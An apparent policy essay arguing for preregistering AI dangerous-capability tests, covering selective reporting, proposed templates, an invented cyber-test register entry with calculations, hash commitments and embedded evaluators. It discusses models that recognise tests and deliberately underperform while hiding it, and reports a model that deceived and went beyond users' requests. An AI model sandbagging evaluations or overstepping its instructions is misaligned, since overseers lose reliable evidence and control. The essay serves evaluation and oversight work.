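A deadline for a safety test does little good if the developer can choose which test counts after seeing the results. Preregistration makes such choices visible by putting a dated plan on file before anyone knows the results. Researchers have proposed several versions for AI tests, not all of them designed for dangerous capabilities.

### What a developer can change after seeing the results

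Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust once they have seen how a model behaves. Vaccaro is concerned with behavioural experiments, such as studies of how models negotiate, where a researcher may keep adjusting until an effect appears. A developer testing for danger would usually prefer to find no effect, but many of the same choices are open to it. In a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, they might look like this:

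| Choice | What the developer could do after a worrying result |
|---|---|
| Model version | Report an earlier snapshot that did worse |
| Prompts | Keep the wording that led to the fewest successes |
| Tools | Decide that one tool was unrealistic and drop the runs that used it |
| Attempts | Report only the runs with a lower limit on computing time |
| Scoring | Count a half-finished attack as a failure |
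| Threshold | Decide that the task was too easy to show a dangerous ability |

Any of these decisions could be reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether one was reasonable or just convenient unless they know when the developer made it.

Vaccaro showed how much such choices can matter by testing models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three standing instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index of anchoring. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between the models. But a researcher who published only one version could have reported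 strong anchoring, none or the reverse, and defended the method each time. Vaccaro estimates that trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies.

Selective reporting has already affected Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If each of 27 equal versions had a random error of about 10 points, the top one would on average score about 20 points too high. Rescoring the chosen version using only new votes would remove this inflation. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies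 they criticised, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

A developer trying to stay below a capability threshold would publish its lowest score instead of its highest. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Arena paper in their reporting standard, but say only that similar problems might arise in safety tests.

Outsiders would struggle to notice if they did. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model-measure combinations, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Different prompts could explain many of those gaps without dishonesty. Evaluation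 cards cover what evaluators publish after a test, and Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made beforehand to preregistration systems.

### PREP-Eval's six phases

The most detailed procedure comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, who cite the drug industry's record of burying bad results as a reason to act. They divide a test into six phases:

1. **Goals.** The evaluators state why they are running the test, which system and version they will test, and what would count as success.
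2. **Design.** They choose a method, justify it and specify how they will analyse the data.
3. **Plan.** They write a timetable and a list of resources, then deposit the plan.
4. **Data collection.** They run pilots, fix problems and carry out the full test.
5. **Analysis.** They explore the data, run the planned analysis and check how uncertain the results are.
6. **Conclusions.** They write a final report and add it to the deposited plan.

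At the end of phase 3, the evaluators deposit a file in a repository that date-stamps it. The file contains everything written up to that point, except sensitive or irrelevant details such as team members' names. It includes the "estimator", the main quantity the test will produce, which is roughly equivalent to a clinical trial's primary outcome. The evaluators can make the file public or show it only to a review board or another trusted party.

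Evaluators may depart from the plan if they record changes as they make them. In the last step of phase 6, they must explain every deviation and upload the final report alongside the original. Carro and colleagues call uploading both versions the desirable minimum, and suggest that teams can also keep every intermediate version in a system such as GitHub.

PREP-Eval leaves one large gap because evaluators look through the results for unexpected patterns at the start of phase 5 and may revise the analysis plan before they run the planned analysis. The equivalent in a drug trial would be unblinding the data before finishing the statistical analysis plan. Readers would learn of the change from the final report, but they would also need the results of the original analysis to judge whether the change mattered. A developer using PREP-Eval for a capability threshold should therefore publish the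 results of both the original and revised analyses.

Carro and colleagues work through six examples:

| Example | Phases completed |
|---|---|
| Finding prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements | All six |
| Fairness in systems of several interacting language models | All six |
| Language models that reflect on their own reasoning | All six |
| A customer service agent | First three |
| How varied a set of red-teaming prompts is | First three |
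| Choosing between two face recognition systems | First three |

The face recognition example is hypothetical. The other five apply the procedure to completed studies, so none of the six shows preregistration working on a study that had yet to be run.

The GPT-3 example shows why that matters. The entry sets a target of prompts that produce false statements more than 70% of the time, and the result was 74%. Carro and colleagues wrote the entry after the study had appeared, so it can't show that the red team chose 70% before seeing 74%. They also point out that the study gave no margin of error, although it tested only 100 prompts. The true rate could be from about 65% to 82%, so the team may not have reached the target.

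Carro and colleagues wrote PREP-Eval mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they doubt that it covers everything a large developer does to test a frontier model. They advise against using it for tests on very short timelines. It also fits human uplift studies poorly, which compare people with and without a model's help. The registration rules that medicine already uses may be a better starting point for those studies.

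### Fixing prompts, error rates and decision rules

Vaccaro's template requires more detail than PREP-Eval does. Researchers deposit the full text of every prompt, the exact dated version of the model, its settings, and limits on tokens and retries. If another model will grade the answers, they also give the grader's version and instructions. They state how they will treat refusals. They must list every model they plan to test and report the results for all of them. At the end of the template, they confirm that they have not begun to collect data.

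Vaccaro's template also requires researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. This is probably its most useful field for dangerous capability tests. A developer could otherwise try fifteen prompts on a new model, register the one that elicited the least capability, and then follow its plan exactly. The template would require the developer to report the other fourteen, so it could hide them only by lying.

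The template allows researchers to change a plan in stages if they write the rule for each change beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, if a model answers fewer than 20% of pilot questions correctly, the researchers give it 500 more tokens of context, and if it answers more than 90%, they switch to harder questions. A developer could protect against weak elicitation in the same way, for example by committing in advance to check the tools and try a second prompt if no run gets past the first step of an attack.

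Kaur, whose calculations on harmless answers appeared earlier, proposes that developers register the categories of harm, the rates of harm they want the test to detect, their sampling method, and their decision criteria. Registering the detectable rate lets readers see in advance how weak the test is. A developer that registered a test able to detect only a 20% success rate could not later present a clean result as evidence that the rate was below 1%.

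The developer has to define in the sampling plan what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the attempts depend on one another. Prompts built from a common template are also partly dependent. If 520 prompts were made up of groups of ten that shared a template, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

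Kaur derives the decision rule from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator might consider releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and start with even odds that the model is dangerous. It should then allow release only if the test lowers those odds to 1:100 or less. Registering how much worse one mistake is than the other would stop a developer from deciding, after a disappointing test, that delay was worse than it had thought.

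Kaur proposes that developers register "before deployment decisions are made", which would allow them to register after they had finished testing. This seems unintended, because Kaur also says that the detectable effect must not be chosen afterwards, but a rule based on this proposal would need to require registration "before the first scored run".

### Reporting standards that refer to a plan

McCaslin and colleagues take a lighter approach in their reporting standard, STREAM. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each. Two criteria concern plans. For full credit, a developer must give the scores that would indicate the presence or absence of a dangerous ability, and state whether it set them before or after running the test. It must also describe what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and state whether it had registered that interpretation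 publicly or with a credible third party.

STREAM gives a model answer in which an imaginary developer sends its rule for raising the risk level to the British and American government testing institutes before testing starts. The level will rise if the AI model meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is that red teamers get around the safeguards at least 40% of the time. A reader could check the published verdict against a rule like that. However, a developer that registered nothing can also get full credit on this point by saying so, because STREAM grades only disclosure.

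McCaslin and colleagues also cite a checklist for rigorous capability tests by Paskov, Byun and colleagues (2025). It includes preregistering the analysis, specifying the prompting methods and computing budget, and providing scores for comparison. According to Carro and colleagues, it recommends preregistration as a gold standard but gives few details of how to do it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers each stage from setting the objective and choosing a benchmark to analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and does not set up a register. It could still help a developer write a good plan, since an evaluator who follows it has to decide the purpose of a test before choosing the questions.

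| Proposal | Aimed at dangerous capabilities? | Plan lodged before testing? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval | Not specifically; covers any AI test | Yes, publicly or privately | Five past studies and one invented case |
| Vaccaro's template | No; behavioural experiments | Yes | Proposal |
| Kaur's plan | Partly; harmful answers, including rare catastrophic ones | Before the decision to release | Calculations for eight existing test suites |
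| STREAM | Yes; chemical and biological benchmarks | Developers state whether they lodged one | Trial grading of existing system cards |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No; automated benchmarks in general | No | Draft guidance |

No developer appears to have publicly registered a plan under any of these proposals before testing a frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, comes closest to using preregistration regularly. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 post in which the institute said that it uses preregistration to speed up its work while maintaining quality. An institute's staff can hold themselves to an unpublished plan, but outsiders can't compare it with the report.

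### An invented register entry for a cyber test

In the entry below, an imaginary developer registers a test of whether its new model can take over a company's network. The entry follows the pattern of the trial register entry for the heart tablet, with fields added from the proposals above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test number and date | Issued by the register before the first scored run |
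| Capability threshold | The developer's highest threshold for cyberattacks |
| Model | The exact snapshot, without refusal training |
| Task | Take control of a simulated company network without human help |
| Starting access | One ordinary employee's account |
| Prompt and tools | Full text and list, which the register holds privately |
| Limit for each run | 24 hours or 100 million tokens, whichever comes first |
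| Number of runs | 20, each on a fresh copy of the network |
| Primary outcome | The model reads a marked file on the main server; a program checks this |
| Broken runs | Repeat any run that the network's own failure cuts short, and log it |
| Decision rule | The threshold counts as crossed if at least 2 of 20 runs succeed |
| Detectable rate | A success rate of 22% would cross the threshold 95% of the time |
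| Pilot work | Three prompts, tried only on an older model |
| Other setups | None planned; the developer will report any it adds |

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks contains no numbers. A model can reach it by finding flaws in well-protected systems, though OpenAI does not specify how many, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. A company needs some breadth in a definition that has to last for years. A register entry could keep that definition and add the number of runs and successes that would count for a particular test.

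The invented rule has a weakness that anyone can calculate from the entry. Suppose the model's true success rate is 10%, and that the runs are independent. The test misses the ability if the model succeeds in none of the 20 runs or in only one:

- No successes: 0.9²⁰ = 0.122
- Exactly one success: 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ = 0.270
- Chance of a miss: 0.122 + 0.270 = 0.392, or about 39%

Now suppose the developer registers nothing. It tests five equivalent setups, each with 20 runs and a slightly different prompt, and reports the most reassuring result. Each setup has a 0.608 chance of crossing the threshold, so on average about three of the five cross it. The chance that all five cross is 0.608⁵ = 0.083. In the other 92% of cases, at least one setup stays below the threshold, and the developer can publish that one as a pass.

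The last column below uses the opposite rule, under which the developer reports all five setups and the threshold counts as crossed if any of them crosses it:

| True success rate | One registered test misses it | Best of five shows a pass | All five stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 99.9% | 22% |
| 10% | 39% | 92% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 7% | 30% | Practically zero |
| 30% | 0.8% | 4% | Practically zero |

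The stricter rule produces more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of only 1% would cross the threshold in about 8% of such five-part tests, compared with 2% for a single test. The developer should therefore choose between the rules before running any tests.

These figures assume that the setups fail independently. If the same obstacle defeated the model in all five, their results would tend to agree, and the chance of at least one reassuring result would fall from 92% towards 39%. The figures also assume that the setups are equivalent, which real ones seldom are. A developer that included a setup with a poor prompt would find a reassuring result more easily.

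Registration addresses the choice among five setups, but not the 39% chance of missing a 10% success rate. To have a 95% chance of detecting that rate with the same two-success rule, the developer would need 46 runs. A reviewer who saw the entry before testing began could ask for that many, which would be more useful than objecting to the sample size after release.

The AI Security Institute's earlier tests show why the entry should also include the outcome and the limits. The institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A developer could describe the same result as a 30% success rate or as an average of 69% of the steps. The number of runs and their token limits also varied between models. Some models had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens, while others had 15 runs of up to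 10 million and only 5 that went up to 100 million. The institute disclosed these differences, and there may have been good practical reasons for them, but a developer could use the same freedom to give an alarming model fewer long runs.

### Logging a setup error

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the network's design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. No security team was defending the network, and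 a setup error gave the model a head start by granting it extra access.

*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control model, failed every run.

Suppose the institute had lodged a public plan with 12 runs for each model and a fixed level of starting access. Its log might then contain two entries:

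| | Setup error | Stopped run |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Models start with the access stated in the entry | 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra |
| What happened | Models started with more access | An infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth run |
| Runs affected | Each one, by model and number | Run 12 |
| When staff noticed | The date, and whether they had seen any results | The date and time |
| Likely effect | Makes success easier | Unknown |
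| Action | Keep the results, label them "extra access" and repeat the test on a corrected network | Count the run as missing, not as a failure, and repeat it if possible |
| Effect on the decision | Open until the repeat, unless staff can show that the access made no difference | None under a two-success rule |

The stopped run doesn't change the result here, because GPT-6 Astra is far above a threshold of two whether a reader counts 11 successes out of 11 or 11 out of 12. In a test with one success so far, a stopped run could decide the outcome, so the developer should specify beforehand how broken runs will be treated.

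The setup error is a harder problem because it may have affected every success. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation, and more runs on the faulty network would add little. Staff would need to check the transcripts to see whether the models relied on the extra access, and ideally rerun the test without it. They should also record whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access. If it did, the comparison between the models still shows a large advance, even if the success rates are too high.

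The institute disclosed the error without a public register. A register would also show the original plan and the date staff noticed the problem. Those details matter because people act on such results quickly. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice would probably be sensible even if a corrected test produced a lower success rate.

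A log is most useful when an error makes a model look safe. If a broken tool caused 12 failures, a developer might accept the result without looking for the cause. A plan can guard against this by requiring staff to run the same checks after failures as after successes.

### What the law makes developers publish

Current rules on frontier AI require developers to publish their general policies and some results, but none requires them to file the plan for a particular test before running it.

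| Rule | What developers publish | What they send to officials |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and a report on each model |
| California's SB 53 | The safety framework, and a report by the time a new model is deployed | Summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company; serious incidents |
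| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The safety framework | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |

Developers that sign the EU code must run state-of-the-art tests for the risks in question and draw on independent sources when they design the tests, as Carro and colleagues note. They also define levels of risk in their frameworks and describe when they will run further tests. The AI Office therefore has the general rules before it receives a model's results, but not necessarily the prompts, the number of runs or the pass mark.

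California's law works in a similar way. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The report on a new model must summarise the risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This requirement is a form of deviation log for thresholds, although a developer could change a threshold after seeing a result and publish the change weeks later.

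New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The stricter 2025 bill would have required detailed records, but only of tests already run.

The published frameworks give outsiders a dated statement of what a developer considers dangerous. But a developer can comply with all three sets of rules and still choose a test's prompts, number of runs and scoring after seeing how the model performs. US drug law gives sponsors less freedom, because they must register the primary outcome of most later-stage trials near the start.

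## Objections to a register of AI tests, and possible answers

Lawmakers could require AI developers, like drug sponsors, to register the main design of a test before they know its result. But AI tests are cheaper, quicker and more private than drug trials, and they are usually designed to detect something the developer hopes not to find. These differences lead to several objections, some of which could be met by writing different rules, while others limit what any register could achieve.

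### A fixed plan could weaken elicitation

Testers often find a model's best performance by trying things that nobody planned. Partway through a cyber test, a red teamer might notice that the model does far better when prompted to map the network first. A plan that ruled out the new prompt would make the model look less capable than it is.

Compulsory preregistration need not prevent chance discoveries. Vaccaro answers this worry by letting researchers explore freely, as long as they label what they find as exploratory. Carro and colleagues describe the plans in their PREP-Eval procedure as "not carved in stone". But a label is not enough in a safety test, because a developer could dismiss an alarming result as merely exploratory.

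The rules for an unplanned run should therefore depend on its result. Readers of a drug trial discount an unplanned success because the sponsor wanted one. But an AI developer usually wants its model to fail, so an unplanned success should count towards the threshold, and an unplanned failure should not cancel a success in the planned runs.

The register entry would then set a minimum effort and a stopping rule. It might require 20 runs with a stated prompt, then tests of new setups until three in a row fail to beat the best score. It could also require several red teams. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out that one team's failure to get dangerous help from a model doesn't show that an equally capable team would fail.

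Testing a model in more setups raises the chance of a false alarm. If the threshold is 2 successes in 20 runs, a model that succeeds in only 1% of runs has about a 16% chance of crossing it by luck in at least one of ten independent setups. The plan could require 46 fresh runs of any setup that crosses, again with a threshold of two successes. That would cut the chance of a false alarm to just over 1%, and a setup with a true success rate of 10% would still nearly always cross again. The developer would apply the extra safeguards until it finished the repeat runs.

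Some developers may do no more than the registered minimum, but outsiders could criticise a low minimum before the test begins. With rules like these, registration should do little harm to elicitation.

### Plans that are dangerous to publish

Publishing a detailed plan for a biological test might reveal a pathogen and the steps that are hardest to get right. Publishing the tasks could also spoil the test, because rivals might train their models on them, and developers often collect web pages for training without checking each one. But even if the tasks are kept secret, a developer can still train on a test it wrote itself.

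Splitting the entry into public and sealed parts would deal with much of this. The public part would give the threshold, the model, the number of runs and the decision rule, while a public body such as the AI Security Institute would hold the prompts and tasks under seal. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through tests, also proposes publishing only what is safe to publish. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep the test questions and control who sees them, which would also stop developers from training on them.

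A developer that doesn't trust any government with its plan could publish a cryptographic fingerprint instead. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. One widely used formula, SHA-256, gives 64 characters whether the file is one line or a thousand pages long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make two different files with the same string. For the imaginary test of whether a model can take over a company's network, the procedure would be:

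1. The developer writes the plan, adds a long random number to the file and computes the fingerprint.
2. It sends only the fingerprint to the register, and an independent service signs it with the date and time.
3. It runs the test.
4. It gives the full file to the public or to an inspector, who computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival that knew everything in the plan except the pass mark, which had to be between 1 and 20 successes, could compute the fingerprint for each of the 20 possible pass marks and see which one matched.

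Software for this already exists. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal by the maker of one such tool, describes how the tool puts nine fields in a file, computes the file's SHA-256 fingerprint and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. Anyone can then check whether the result met the registered standard and whether someone has altered the plan.

A match proves that the plan existed by the timestamp's date and has not changed since, but not that the plan was good or the result is correct. A dishonest developer could also run the test before computing the fingerprint, or report a run that did not follow the plan. The tool's maker considers the main technical gap to be the missing link between a plan and evidence from the actual run.

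A developer could lodge 20 plans, with pass marks from 1 to 20, and reveal only the one that gives the answer it wants. The register can prevent this by listing every fingerprint under the developer's name and setting a deadline for revealing the plan behind each one. Nineteen unrevealed plans would then be easy to spot, but someone would have to enforce the deadline, and regulators have seldom enforced deadlines for reporting trial results.

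Hardly anyone uses such tools yet. According to Manifund, the preregistration field in Evaluation Cards, the reporting system from Reuel and colleagues, was empty for all 635 benchmarks covered. The tool's maker also read 29 case studies from a Singapore programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but could work out the decision rule in only three. These counts come from someone seeking money for a solution, but they are consistent with the lack of registered plans among developers.

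One assurance firm told the maker that its assessment plans already set the criteria before testing. That may satisfy a client who holds the plan, but outsiders would have to take the firm's word for the date. Sealed entries and fingerprints mostly address the fear of revealing dangerous methods, but they don't show whether the developer had already seen the results.

### Testing first and registering afterwards

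A company could hardly give its heart tablet to 2,000 patients in secret and register the trial later, because hospitals, pharmacists, ethics committees and the patients would know about it. Many of the outside parties are also legally accountable for their part in the work. An AI test is easier to hide, since one employee can run it over a weekend. If each run cost $50, the estimate for the quickest run on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, a 20-run test would cost $1,000.

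In a 2023 passage that Vaccaro quotes, Horton and colleagues wrote of preregistering behavioural experiments on AI models that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to search for a convenient result, so a prior commitment matters more. Many researchers endorse PROSPERO, a register for reviews of existing research, even though reviewers could read the studies before they register. Vaccaro's reply is a good argument that registration is needed, but it doesn't show that anyone could catch a developer who tested before registering.

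Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either, because outsiders could rerun the final test and get the same result without learning how many other versions the developer had tried. As Vaccaro notes, few reviewers have the time or money to test the alternatives themselves.

The register could make secret rehearsals harder by requiring developers to lodge their test plans before training ends. The date would then show that nobody had tested the finished model by then. Staff could still rehearse on an earlier snapshot, but they would have to guess how much the final model would improve. OpenAI accepted a similar principle in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, where it wrote that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good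 results. That documentation could include a test plan.

An outside body could also choose the tasks after the developer lodges the plan, perhaps by drawing 20 at random from a pool of 200. A developer that had practised on 20 tasks from the pool would on average have seen only two of those drawn. But it would still have learned roughly how well its model performs, so it could pick a pass mark the model was likely to reach. The outside body should therefore keep the whole pool secret, and preferably set the pass mark too.

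A tamper-evident log would protect the record of the runs. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone deletes run 7, the fingerprint stored with run 8 no longer matches the entry before it. The developer would send the newest fingerprint to an outside body every day, so that it could not rebuild the whole chain later without being detected. But an employee could still run the model unlogged by copying it to a computer without the logging software. Logging every use of a snapshot would be safer than logging only the official tests, but someone would still have to check for unlogged copies.

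### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who work inside a company are more likely to hear about an unregistered test. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would send staff to work at the company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms:

| Subject | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
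|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Models | A handful, including at least one that only OpenAI uses |
| Tests | Selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs |
| Further access | OpenAI decides, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Money | OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff |
| Publication | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
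| Full report | Goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The transcripts of earlier runs could reveal tests that OpenAI never reported. But OpenAI chooses which tests Transluce sees, and results from internal-only models, which outsiders know least about, can't be published. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people inside OpenAI for four months and permission to publicly explain the limits on their work.

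Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the arrangements far weaker than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to its employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

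Conversations with staff may be more useful than documents for finding unregistered tests. A developer can leave a secret test out of its files, but the people who ran it would still know about it.

A compulsory register would also make secret tests harder to excuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this argument about a proposal to register plans for high-risk AI research. If a forbidden project goes ahead, either officials misjudged the plan or the researchers evaded registration, which is a flagrant violation in itself. Today, a developer that runs a test before deciding whether to report it usually breaks no rule. With only a register, though, a developer willing to lie could still hide an early test much more easily than a drug company could.

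### One entry for many versions

Drug makers must repeat their tests if they change the product, but AI developers may produce new versions every few weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is not enough. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. But if developers had to write a separate plan for every version, including those still in development, the register would fill with near-identical entries that nobody would read.

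Developers could instead register a standing plan for each test, with fixed tasks, a fixed number of runs and a fixed decision rule. They would add one line for each version tested, giving the date, fingerprint and result, so twelve versions would need only one plan. The plan would also state what triggers a new test, such as a set amount of extra training, new tools or a jump in the score on a quick screening test.

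The FDA faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. It had approved more than 800 of these devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI. Since 2022, US law has allowed their makers to get a plan for future changes approved, so they don't need to apply again for each change the plan covers.

Grouping versions into families would save more work. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for a register of models. Developers would keep full information only on each family's most capable model in each measurable respect, and confirm or correct their entries twice a year. That timetable would be too slow for tests, because developers may replace a model within three months. A developer might also choose a weak version to represent the family, so the plan should require the developer to test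 whichever version scored highest in screening. The pace of change is a reason to adapt the form of entry, but it does not rule out a register.

### Models that recognise a test

A developer can register a test, follow the plan exactly and still get a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model could take over the simulated network in 20% of runs, but detects the test in 90% of them and deliberately fails those. It would then succeed in only 2% of runs. Under the two-success rule, a test of 20 runs would miss the ability 94% of the time, compared with 7% if the model performed at full ability in every run.

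Requiring developers to register a plan before testing constrains the developer, but it can't stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. The entry could require staff to search the transcripts for signs of recognition and specify what happens if they find many, such as treating a clean result as inconclusive. But if a model conceals that it has recognised the test, its written reasoning would contain few signs. Longer tests and better elicitation wouldn't necessarily help either.

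*Declare and Justify* deals with the problem more directly by proposing that regulators make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests of dangerous capabilities, and that development should halt if they can't. One such assumption is that a model is unlikely to be dangerous if testers can't get it to perform well on stand-in tasks. That assumption fails if the testers did a poor job of drawing out the model's abilities or the model underperformed on purpose. A register could hold the developer's justification, and reviewers could challenge it before the test.

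Halting development is a severe remedy when nobody can reliably rule out deliberate underperformance. A regulator that applied it strictly might have to stop most work on the strongest models. Some people would welcome that, but they would need to argue for it on its merits rather than introduce it as a condition of registration. Evaluation awareness remains a serious objection to relying on clean results, whether or not the tests are registered.

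### Who could refuse an unregistered test?

Drug companies registered their trials partly because the leading medical journals would otherwise refuse to publish them. The FDA could also refuse to approve a drug. AI developers, by contrast, publish their own system cards and generally need no approval to release a model. Vaccaro asks conferences, journals and funding agencies to promote or require preregistration. These bodies could influence university researchers, but they have little power over a company that pays for its own tests and publishes the results itself.

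An approval system would be a much stronger control. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA's oversight of medical devices. It proposed approval gates at which developers would have to show that their models were safe, with checks continuing after release.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), arguing that approval regulation, applied simplistically, would suit frontier AI poorly. Officials would struggle to define the product, since one model can serve many purposes and change after release. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, which may spread beyond the model's users. Several companies may also share in building and deploying a model.

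*Certified Safe* cites Carpenter and Ezell but still argues that approval deserves serious consideration. Its system would cover only the largest projects, which would need approval before large-scale training and again before release. It also lists steps that governments should take before they require approval for frontier models. That order seems sensible, because without reliable tests, an official can't reliably decide whether to approve a model.

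A register demands less of officials than approval does, because they would need to check only whether a plan came before its results and whether the developer followed it, not whether the model is safe. Carpenter and Ezell's first difficulty still applies in a milder form, since each entry must identify the exact model and tools. Their second also applies, because nobody can register a test for a harm they have not thought of.

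The gate could also apply to evidence instead of to models. A regulator or customer could announce that it would give no weight to a clean result unless the developer had registered the test first. An alarming result would count either way. The developer could still run any test it liked, but it would have to register before it knew the outcome if it wanted to use a reassuring one. That is how the journal editors' rule worked. Several groups could apply it:

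| Who could refuse | What they could refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | To accept an unregistered clean result as evidence that a developer has assessed a risk | They need the legal power to do so and staff to check |
| Large buyers, including governments | To buy a model without registered tests | They may want the strongest model more than the best evidence |
| Insurers | To cover the developer, or to cover it at the normal price | They have few past claims on which to base prices |
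| Outside evaluators | To test a model or endorse a result without a plan | They depend on the developer for access |
| Cloud companies and app makers | To host or use the model | Some are also developers or investors |

Regulators are the most promising candidates to enforce a register, particularly the EU's AI Office, which can already demand information from developers and fine them. Government departments could act sooner through their contracts, without waiting for a new law on AI. Insurers look weaker for the worst risks because a policy has a maximum payout, which gives an insurer little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times that amount or a thousand times.

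Evaluators could still make useful demands. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report publicly. A registered decision rule would give them a dated claim to check. But if one evaluator insisted on registration and its competitors didn't, a developer could invite a competitor instead. Kaur also argues that only independent evaluation can deal with a developer's conflict of interest. Registering a test on time does not establish that the test was good enough to support the claim, which Kaur says evaluators should judge.

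No one yet appears to have made registration a condition of accepting an AI test. PRML's maker has promised to put the project into maintenance mode unless, by 1 February 2027, somebody requires one of its receipts, pays to use the tool or builds it into other testing software as an option. The lack of such a condition is therefore a strong objection to a voluntary register, but a weaker one to a compulsory register, since lawmakers could impose the condition when they create the register.

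### GPT-6.1 Astra and the tests nobody reports

Developers sometimes act on bad results without a register. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had seen what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond what users had asked without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as a delay and reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

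OpenAI gave up the planned launch of a model it had called state of the art in several fields, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't always determine what developers release. This case counts against the objection that developers will ignore or hide every bad result.

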